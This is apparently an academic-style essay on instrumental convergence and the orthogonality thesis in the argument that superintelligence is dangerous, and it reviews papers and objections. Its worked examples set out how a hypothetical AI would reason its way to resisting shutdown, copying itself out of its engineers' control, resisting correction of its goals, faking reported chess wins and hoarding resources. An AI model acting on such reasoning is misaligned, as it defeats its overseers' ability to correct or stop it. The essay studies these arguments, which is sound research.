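# Instrumental convergence in the case that superintelligence is dangerous

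## What is instrumental convergence, and what argument is it part of?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims would have reason to pursue many of the same means. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own a football club could both use money and more years to work. Philosophers and computer scientists have applied this idea to artificial intelligence since the 2000s. They argue that a machine far more capable than any human would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from interfering with it, whether its task was to cure a disease or make paperclips. Some of them conclude that building such a machine could be catastrophic for humanity.

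Instrumental convergence is only one step in the longer argument for that conclusion, and a person can accept that step while rejecting the ones before and after it.

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields. He excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it was good only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. He also excluded the scientific community, which does things no single person could do but is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and can't, for example, hold a conversation.

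A *goal-directed agent* is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on outcomes it favours. For example, a driver heading for the airport will take another road if the motorway is closed. A dishwasher is not a goal-directed agent, because it runs through its programme whether or not there are plates inside. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) similarly describes artificial agents as AI systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. In Tarsney's view, a language model on its own fits this description poorly, but it fits better once a developer builds it into a larger system that takes an objective from a user, makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts to the results.

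Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for describing how it selects actions. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the worry about power-seeking machines depends on their being very good at the tasks that are useful for gaining power, not on their being conscious or having humanlike desires.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with something else it wants. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, gives the example of drivers. They have many different destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point, so one can guess that a car will stop at a filling station without knowing where it is going. *Intrinsic values*, a University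 of Hong Kong teaching page, notes that the same thing can be valuable in both ways at once. Someone may keep fit in order to play tennis and also simply like being fit. Most people value their own survival in both ways, but a machine might value its survival only as a means.

Agents are rarely certain what their actions will cause, so they need a way to compare gambles. An action's *expected utility* is the sum of the values the agent places on its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose the walker values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0. Bringing the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it at home is worth 0.7 × 10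 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the walker should bring it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it at home is worth 9, so the walker should leave it.

Much of the literature models a superintelligence as an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. As Tarsney stresses, this is an assumption about how the agent reasons from ends to means, and it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, including one by number of paperclips.

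### The two theses

Instrumental convergence got its standard wording in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which pairs it with a second thesis about the goals of machines.

The *orthogonality thesis* is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't include judging what is worth wanting. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may lack the memory for very complicated goals. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence whichever goal they liked.

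The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that there are several things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that this holds across "a wide range of final goals" and of situations. Bostrom infers that these instrumental values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The 2012 paper covers five of them:

- self-preservation: staying in existence to work towards the final goal;
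- goal-content integrity: keeping its present final goals from changing;
- cognitive enhancement: reasoning better and knowing more;
- technological perfection: finding more efficient ways to turn what it has into what it values;
- resource acquisition: getting hold of matter, energy, space and time.

Bostrom argues separately for each of the five instrumental goals, and Bales and colleagues observe that some of these arguments could succeed even if others fail. The thesis covers "a wide range" of final goals, but not all of them. Bales and colleagues give the example of an agent whose final goal is to do nothing, which would have little use for money.

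Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization in a single sentence, joining them with the word "implying". Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the much stronger claim that agents are likely to pursue these things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. People who find the thesis obvious usually have Goal Realization in mind, but Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

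### From the paperclip example to *Superintelligence*

The best-known illustration of instrumental convergence is older than the thesis. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories, while resisting any attempt to alter its goal.

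*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, credits the example to a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. Many readers thought the lesson was that people might give a machine the wrong instructions. But according to the entry, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people ask for one thing and the machine's internal processes settle on an entirely different goal, which looks arbitrary from the outside.

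Bostrom was fairly hopeful in 2003. In his paper from that year, he already argued that an agent would not deliberately change its own top goal, but he found this reassuring, because a superintelligence that started out friendly could be relied on not to make itself unfriendly. He even suggested that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, since it could help reduce other dangers such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war.

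The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument out of such examples in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. He argues that a sufficiently advanced system of any design would tend to improve itself, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently, and guard its utility function (the part of the system that assigns a value to each outcome) against modification. He calls these tendencies "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

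*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of the talk that accompanied the paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, unless its designers were very careful, the robot would break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off. It would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) makes the case for self-protection more briefly, arguing that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess once it is off. Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, while very smart adults kept disputing it vociferously.

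Bostrom's 2012 paper kept the idea behind "AI drives" but avoided the word "drive". Bostrom thought the word would suggest that instrumental goals act on a machine the way hunger acts on a person, who feels its tug and sometimes resists it. He offered filing taxes as a counterexample. It is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with much else they want, but we would not normally say that people have a drive to do it. Popular accounts of machines with a survival instinct can obscure this point. The convergence thesis requires only that an agent work out which means serve its ends.

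Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove its own inconsistencies, where the drawbacks were not too great, until it behaved like the expected-utility maximiser of economics textbooks. Bostrom saw no strong general reason for an agent to do this, since it loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone able to exploit them.

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, Bostrom's 2014 book, uses both the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?". In the reconstruction by the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Bostrom also relies on the thesis that the first superintelligence, simply by being first, could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence and shape the future. If it also had goals quite unlike human ones and reason to acquire resources without limit, it could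 have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction, because human beings depend on many of those resources and are themselves made of useful atoms.

The book also makes a stronger claim, which the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes, that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book, also read Bostrom as arguing that catastrophe is the likely default. The reasoning as the blog lays it out supports only the much weaker claim that catastrophe could happen.

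The concept of power is now central to the debate, but Tarsney notes that it plays little explicit role in the founding papers, Omohundro's from 2008 and Bostrom's from 2012. Later writers used it to group the various goals, since an agent must exist to have any power, and resources, information and better reasoning all add to what it can do. *Power*, in this loose sense, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. *Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep power beyond what the assigned task calls for.

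### The argument in four steps

With that vocabulary, the case that superintelligence is dangerous goes roughly like this:

1. People build very capable goal-directed agents.
2. The final goals of some of these agents are not ours.
3. Those agents have reason to seek power, whatever their final goals happen to be.
4. They succeed, at our expense.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad discusses, has six premises, but four steps are enough to show where instrumental convergence belongs, which is in the third step only.

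The third step alone does not imply that superintelligence is dangerous. A superintelligence devoted to human health, as its designers intended, would also have reason to keep running and acquire more computers, because it could then do more for human health. The incentive becomes dangerous when the superintelligence's goals give no weight to people. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to indifference, not malice. Even an agent with such goals may behave well as long as doing so serves them. Bostrom grants that people might arrange circumstances so that a machine whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi does best by promoting human welfare. But he thinks the machine would change its behavior at once if it came to expect more decimals from a world without people.

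The orthogonality thesis supports only part of the second step, by denying that a sufficiently intelligent machine must have good goals. Whether actual machines will have bad goals depends on how people build them. The fourth step also depends on how capable the agents are and what humans could do to stop them. A chess robot with every reason to stay on poses little threat if it can't prevent anyone from unplugging it.

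People can agree about one step of the argument and still disagree about the whole. Tarsney defends a version of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but is unsure how much weight the full argument deserves, partly because it is unclear whether giving machines the right goals will be hard. Refuting the third step would not show that superintelligence is safe. Bales and colleagues note in a footnote that people might give an AI power-seeking goals on purpose, in which case its power-seeking would not depend on instrumental convergence.

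## Why would agents with different goals want the same things?

A hypothetical machine illustrates the reasoning behind the five convergent goals. Its only final goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It computes 1 million digits a day, and its hardware will last for 100 days. It places no value on its own existence.

### Self-preservation

Suppose engineers plan to switch the machine off after day 10. If it complies, it will compute 10 million digits. It could instead spend its first day trying to prevent the shutdown, for example by copying itself to a computer the engineers don't control. If it succeeds, it loses a day and computes 99 million digits. Suppose that if it fails, the engineers notice and switch it off at once, so it computes nothing. Resisting with a probability *p* of success then produces an average of 99*p* million digits, which is more than 10 million whenever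 *p* is above 10/99, or roughly 10%. If the engineers instead let a machine they had caught run until day 10, it would lose only one day's digits by failing. Resisting would then produce more digits on average than complying whenever the chance of success was above 1 in 90.

Bostrom's general argument has the same form. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then.

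The reason to resist disappears if the goal is to compute as many digits as possible by day 10. Complying still yields 10 million, while even successful resistance yields only 9 million. It also disappears if the engineers will start an identical machine on day 11 and the goal is for the digits to be computed, no matter which machine does it. Complying then yields 100 million digits in total, a million more than resisting. Bostrom similarly argues that preserving a particular body may matter little to software agents, which can switch bodies and copy themselves. He claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. Gallow, who tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that an agent whose only goal is to kill itself, and which can do so straight away, has no reason to stay alive.

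### Goal-content integrity

Now suppose the engineers leave the machine running, but after day 10 they will reprogram it to compute digits of the number *e*. The machine would survive, but it would produce 90 million fewer digits of pi, the same loss as if they had switched it off. Its present goal therefore gives it the same reason to resist. This is why Bostrom regards keeping one's final goals as in a sense even more fundamental than survival. The argument applies only to final goals. The machine should readily give up a subgoal, such as perfecting a certain algorithm, once it finds a better way to produce more digits.

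Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its final goals deliberately:

- Social signalling: if others can see an agent's goals, it may gain from having goals they trust. An agent that comes to value keeping its promises for their own sake, and lets others verify this, can make deals that it would otherwise miss.
- Other people's preferences: others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have reason to please them or to frustrate them.
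- Preferences about its own goals: an agent might have the final goal of becoming the sort of agent that is moved by compassion.
- Storage costs: if part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it.

People sometimes change their goals knowingly too. Someone who doesn't care much for children now may decide to have a child, expecting to value that child for its own sake later.

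Gallow adds a case in which changing a goal is the best way to achieve it. An agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and its only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes its goal back. If the agent insists on keeping its goal, it can never press the left button. If it lets its goal change, it will alternate between the buttons and press the left one half the time.

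How willing an agent is to change its goals also depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves several results about this for idealised agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use from then on. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ < 1.

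Their example is an agent whose job is to win at chess, and which discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. What it does next depends on its design:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug, because this gives it a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. After that it may care only about surviving, and about stopping anyone from changing it back.
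- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but doesn't realise that rewriting itself will change how it acts. It is indifferent to the bug, so it might use it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also scores the future by its present utility function, and foresees that its rewritten self would stop trying to win. It leaves the bug alone.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that a realistic agent will make only harmless changes to itself, after which it still acts optimally by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it, a restriction that Everitt and colleagues removed. Under their theorem, a realistic chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

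The theorem is compatible with the exceptions because its assumptions rule them out. Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes can't depend on how it has rewritten itself, so nobody in the model rewards an agent for having trustworthy goals. They also assume that utility doesn't depend on the rewriting, which excludes agents that have preferences about their own goals. Their agent can combine any action with any rewrite, whereas each of Gallow's buttons links an action to a particular rewrite.

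If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

### The timing problem

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Defenders of instrumental convergence rely on means-rationality, since they usually also accept the orthogonality thesis. But Southan and colleagues argue that dropping a goal never violates means-rationality.

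Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will no longer have this goal on the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She paints all through the first day without pressing the button. On the second day she stops, but by then she has no goal that painting would serve. So it is hard to name a moment when she failed to take the means to a goal she had.

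The obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day by giving up her goal, since it would normally be irrational to throw away something she will need tomorrow, such as the paint. Southan and colleagues reply that the goal is a special case. If Marian threw away the paint, she would still have a goal that she couldn't achieve, but once she gives up the goal, she no longer has it to fail at.

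The best answer to this came from a critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. The critic argued that someone is means-irrational if they fail to take the necessary means to an end, whether or not they still have that end when the failure occurs. For example, on the first day, Marian wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses the button. She chooses not to press it, so she fails to take a necessary means to something she wants at that moment.

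The two sides seem to disagree about what having a goal means. Another participant in the discussion distinguished two kinds of agent. One judges every future state by its current values, so it has a clear reason to protect them. The other judges each state by the values it will have at the time, so it lacks that reason, but it would want to give itself very easy goals, like the hedonistic chess player. Southan accepts neither description. On Southan's view, an agent can foresee that a goal it abandons will go unfulfilled and regard this as irrelevant, because the goal will no longer be its own.

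The critic's answer looks decisive for the pi machine, which ranks whole outcomes by how many digits of pi they contain. It ranks an outcome with 10 million digits below one with 100 million, whatever it wants on day 50. The same reasoning applies to any agent that maximises expected utility by its present utility function. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the claim that every possible rational agent must protect its goals, because some agents might hold their goals in the looser way that Southan describes.

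Even then, much of the worry remains. Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and argues only that giving it up isn't irrational. Southan also calls the paper's target narrow, and finds it plausible that AI systems will, for other reasons, have preferences that lead them to preserve themselves.

### Cognitive enhancement

An agent that knows more and reasons better will tend to make better decisions, whatever its goal. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this for knowledge in 1967. He showed that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

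In the earlier umbrella example, the walker faced a 30% chance of rain, and the best choice was to bring the umbrella, which is worth 8. With a free and perfect forecast, the walker can leave the umbrella at home on the 70% of days that are dry and get 10, and bring it on the other days and get 8. The expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the forecast is worth 1.4.

In general, let the possible results of an observation be E₁, E₂ and so on. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability of each result, and EU(A | Eₖ) for the expected utility of an act A given that result. An agent that chooses without looking gets

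max over A of Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(A | Eₖ),

while an agent that looks first gets

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · [max over A of EU(A | Eₖ)].

The second quantity can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still choose the same act after every result. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the agent sees. As Bostrom notes, information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing to such an agent. The pi machine has no use for tomorrow's weather forecast unless, for example, a storm might cut its power.

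The theorem needs several assumptions, and the essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases where they fail. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may prefer not to learn who the murderer is, because knowing would spoil the novel. In another case, a psychologist has put a dollar into whichever of two boxes she predicts you will take. You can expect to get the dollar if you choose without reading anything. But if you first read a note that is 90% likely to name the right box, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents.

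Gallow gives an example in which an agent would give up resources to stay ignorant. A reliable predictor awards the agent 100 paperclips in advance if it expects the agent to hand over one paperclip later. An agent that learns the prediction before choosing has no reason to hand anything over, so the predictor expects it to refuse and awards it nothing. Some agents will therefore give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, because they will then hand over one more and finish with 9. This depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and an agent that could commit itself to a plan would do better, finishing with 99. But cases like these may matter more for software than for people, since others may be able to read an agent's code and predict what it will do. Bostrom himself warns that the standard model of information assumes that agents are not transparent to each other.

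Good's theorem is about evidence, and its proof assumes an agent that already reasons perfectly. Extending it to better reasoning is a reasonable analogy, because a real machine can't predict the result of a long calculation, so finishing it is rather like making an observation.

Acquiring evidence or intelligence usually takes resources, and most of Bostrom's exceptions concern that use of resources. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever itself. The larva of the sea squirt swims around until it finds a good rock, attaches permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. But Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals are fairly unbounded and it could gain a decisive advantage by becoming the first superintelligence.

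### Technological perfection

For the pi machine, better technology could be a faster algorithm. Suppose nobody plans to switch it off, and it can spend 5 days writing an algorithm that doubles its speed from 1 million to 2 million digits a day. Over 100 days, it would then have 95 days to use the new algorithm and would compute 190 million digits instead of 100 million. Over 8 days, it would compute only 6 million instead of 8 million. Writing the algorithm increases the total only if the machine runs for more than 10 days.

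Being able to switch to a better algorithm also makes survival more valuable. If the engineers will switch the machine off after day 10, upgrading gains it nothing. But if it first spends a day successfully resisting shutdown, it can then upgrade and compute 188 million digits in the time left. Under the harsher assumption that a failed attempt yields nothing, resistance is now worthwhile at a success rate of about 5%, compared with 10% without the upgrade.

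Bostrom points out that new technology takes more than development time, since an agent must also learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. Whether the technology is worth adopting also depends on whose goals are at stake. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them, because the looms threatened to make their skills worthless.

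Bostrom thinks the argument is strongest for a "singleton", here meaning a superintelligence that faces no serious rivals and can set global policy alone. Even a singleton might leave some technologies undeveloped because it is too impatient to invest in them, has a final goal that forbids them, has promised not to develop them, or fears they would help rebels if its power ever weakened.

### Resource acquisition

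More computers would let the pi machine compute more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them if it gains more resources than it uses to get them. It is less obvious why an agent would keep acquiring resources without limit. People often gather wealth for status, so one might expect a superintelligence with no one to impress to stop at a modest level.

Bostrom gives two reasons why agents with different goals would want more resources. With advanced enough technology, an agent could use matter and energy to further almost any goal, for example by building backup systems and defences. Acquiring more would also take much less effort. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, it can colonise much of the reachable universe by building only the first probe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect that planet, or to calculate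 how best to use it.

Bostrom extends the argument to an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. This depends heavily on checking having no downside by the agent's own standards. If each check reduces the agent's utility by even a small fixed amount, another check will eventually not be worth making.

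An agent that can't gather resources efficiently may not find them worth pursuing, and one that arrives late may find that competitors have taken everything within reach. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that competition can also make an agent more aggressive. A superintelligence would prefer that people not build a rival, because it might have to share the universe with that rival or be destroyed by it. It doesn't control when people might succeed, so it could have reason to act early.

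### When the reasons run out

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Making itself cleverer, inventing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. The pi machine differs in three ways: its goal extends far into the future, extra resources keep producing more of what it wants, and it can get them without giving up too much. If any of these conditions fails, the reason to gather resources can weaken or vanish.

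The argument also depends on what counts as helping with a goal. Bostrom's definition refers to the chances of a goal "being realized", which suits a goal like getting the milk, because it is either achieved or not. The definition suits the pi machine less well, because no number of digits completes its goal, so the sums above compare expected numbers of digits instead. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither kind supports the frightening versions of the argument.

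A defender of convergence might say that costs hardly matter for a superintelligence because it could acquire resources so easily. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs are low means assuming something about the agent's desires. A machine might, for example, hate to interrupt its calculations. The objection is fair for dislikes like this one, but other costs depend on how capable the agent is. If a more capable pi machine with the same goal could write the faster algorithm in an hour instead of 5 days, it would give up about 42,000 digits instead of 5 million.

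## What does the orthogonality thesis add?

Long before anyone applied the idea to machines, philosophers argued that people with different aims have reason to want the same things, and they usually drew optimistic conclusions from it. Sharadin collects several examples. On a common reading of Kant, people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their aims, so each has reason to want a world where people help one another. John Rawls argued that people with very different ideas of the good life would all want certain "primary goods", such as rights and income, and he used this to defend his principles of justice. Bostrom reaches a much darker conclusion because he combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, so the agents in his argument may want things that no person has ever wanted.

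### Two reassurances and four positions

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis answer different reassurances. The orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence guarantees good goals, so it answers the reassurance that a sufficiently intelligent machine would know better than to do anything terrible. Stuart Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to oppose this instinct, which he summed up as "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes a similar unspoken assumption, that better-performing systems will also be safer.

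Instrumental convergence gives a reason to doubt the other reassurance, that a machine with a harmless goal, such as counting grains of sand, would itself be harmless. Even a sand-counting machine could use the resources that people depend on.

A person can accept or reject each thesis separately, so there are four possible positions.

If both theses are true, neither intelligence nor an innocent-sounding goal is enough to make a machine safe. Further argument is still needed to show that people will build goal-directed superintelligences, that these machines' goals will conflict with ours, and that the machines will achieve them despite our opposition.

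If orthogonality is true but convergence is false, a superintelligence could still have a goal that is harmful in itself, and its intelligence wouldn't make it reconsider. But a machine whose goal was to count sand might do only that. The danger would depend on the goal, so designers who gave a machine a modest goal would have much less to fear.

If convergence is true but orthogonality is false, the danger depends on which goals a superintelligence must have. If it must want what is morally best, it would gather power and use it well. But someone could also deny orthogonality by claiming that every AI will end up caring only about its own survival, whatever its designers intended. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on an online reference site, mentions this view, which is bleaker than Bostrom's. The entry also points out that orthogonality gives reason for hope as well as worry.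 If almost any goal is possible, people can build an AI with good goals, but an AI they get wrong won't correct itself.

If both theses are false, the general argument loses most of its support, but some dangers remain. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better than us in a few strategically important areas. So even if every superintelligence had to be good, a less capable AI could still be dangerous.

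### Why almost any goal might be possible

Bostrom begins by noting that we know few kinds of mind. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

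This makes it risky to guess a machine's goals from our own, but it doesn't prove much. As Arbital concedes, an argument from the number of possible minds would work equally well for any other property. The entry has a better argument. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, and we would still eat and do useful research along the way. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer it just as well as someone who wanted the money. A critic of this argument has to explain why wanting paperclips for their own sake would make an agent worse at getting them.

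Bostrom also draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. For example, believing that a charity saves lives will lead you to donate only if you want something donating would achieve, such as saving lives. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still have no wish to act on any of them.

The orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also work in such an alien way that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, but still steers reliably towards some outcome.

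The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, which covers finding means but not judging ends. He illustrates the definition with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at planning, for instance by scheduling all his dental surgery for Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to appreciate moral facts.

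A paperclip maximiser would be no less able to build things if we adopted a richer definition of intelligence that excluded it.

### Possible is not the same as likely

These arguments are only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. People discussing AI risk often confuse this with two stronger claims. The first is that a superintelligence has a substantial chance of having bad goals. The second is that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated, so you can't infer anything about a machine's goals from how intelligent it is. If you also assume that its goal is drawn at random from all conceivable goals, few of which would let people survive, disaster looks almost certain.

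Neither claim follows from the thesis. You can't predict what a printing press's owner will print from the fact that it can print almost any text. The name probably adds to the confusion, since "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". One commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* called the in-principle version obviously true and the practical version obviously false, because some combinations of intelligence and goals are much easier for people to build than others. Bostrom himself thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with humanlike values. He may be right, but that is a separate claim about engineering that needs evidence about how people make these systems.

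Writers also disagree about how independent goals are from intelligence. Arbital distinguishes the claim that an agent with a given goal could exist from a strong form, which says that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty or complication beyond that of the goal itself. Jessica Taylor rejects the strong form in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), arguing that an agent has to express its goals in terms of some picture of the world, and that greater intelligence changes the picture. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind like ours, but it may be awkward for a mind that thinks in terms of far more advanced physics. Such a mind would have to decide what its old goal means in its new terms, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to do this. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes a related engineering point, that full generality is so demanding that real systems will compromise on it.

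If Taylor is right, some goals will fit badly with high intelligence. But Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. Reflection could narrow the range of goals and still leave many that are bad for us.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for danger depends on an ambiguity. They reconstruct it with two premises:

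1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument's defenders conclude from these premises that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the premises then use "intelligence" in different senses, which makes the argument invalid. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal.

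Using one meaning throughout doesn't help, in their view. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false, because people are generally intelligent and sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful, because the program AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human without threatening anyone.

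Müller and Cannon explain the difference in terms of "frames". A chess program considers only the board. An adult playing against a child can step back, decide that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would also have to step back from the board and realise that it needs electricity, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also ask whether winning matters. They list thoughts that the standard story seems to allow a superintelligent Go player, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and others that it seems to rule out, such as that some things are more important than winning. They find the line between the allowed and excluded thoughts arbitrary.

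The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything people can, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, and killing everyone would not change the number of wins, then the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false.

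That answer relies on an unsympathetic reading of "utility". In an online discussion with critics of their paper, Müller and Cannon explained that they meant it in Jeremy Bentham's sense, in which pain is bad and pleasure is good. Killing everyone could then have negative utility whatever the Go-playing machine wants, and the machine could work this out. Häggström's other answer is better, namely that the machine might agree that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure and still do it, because it cares only about Go.

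In the same online discussion, Müller and Cannon said they interpret orthogonality to mean that an agent can't consider such moral questions at all. A critic replied that agents can consider anything without being moved by it. Bostrom's wording supports the critic, since his thesis is about final goals and doesn't limit what an agent can think about. Both premises can therefore be about general intelligence, including a talent for moral philosophy, without the second becoming obviously false, so the charge of equivocation fails.

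People sometimes change their goals after reflection, so a defender of orthogonality has to explain why a superintelligence might not. Häggström appeals to goal-content integrity, arguing that a paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would usually keep the goal it has.

Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximiser agrees because this gets it more paperclips.

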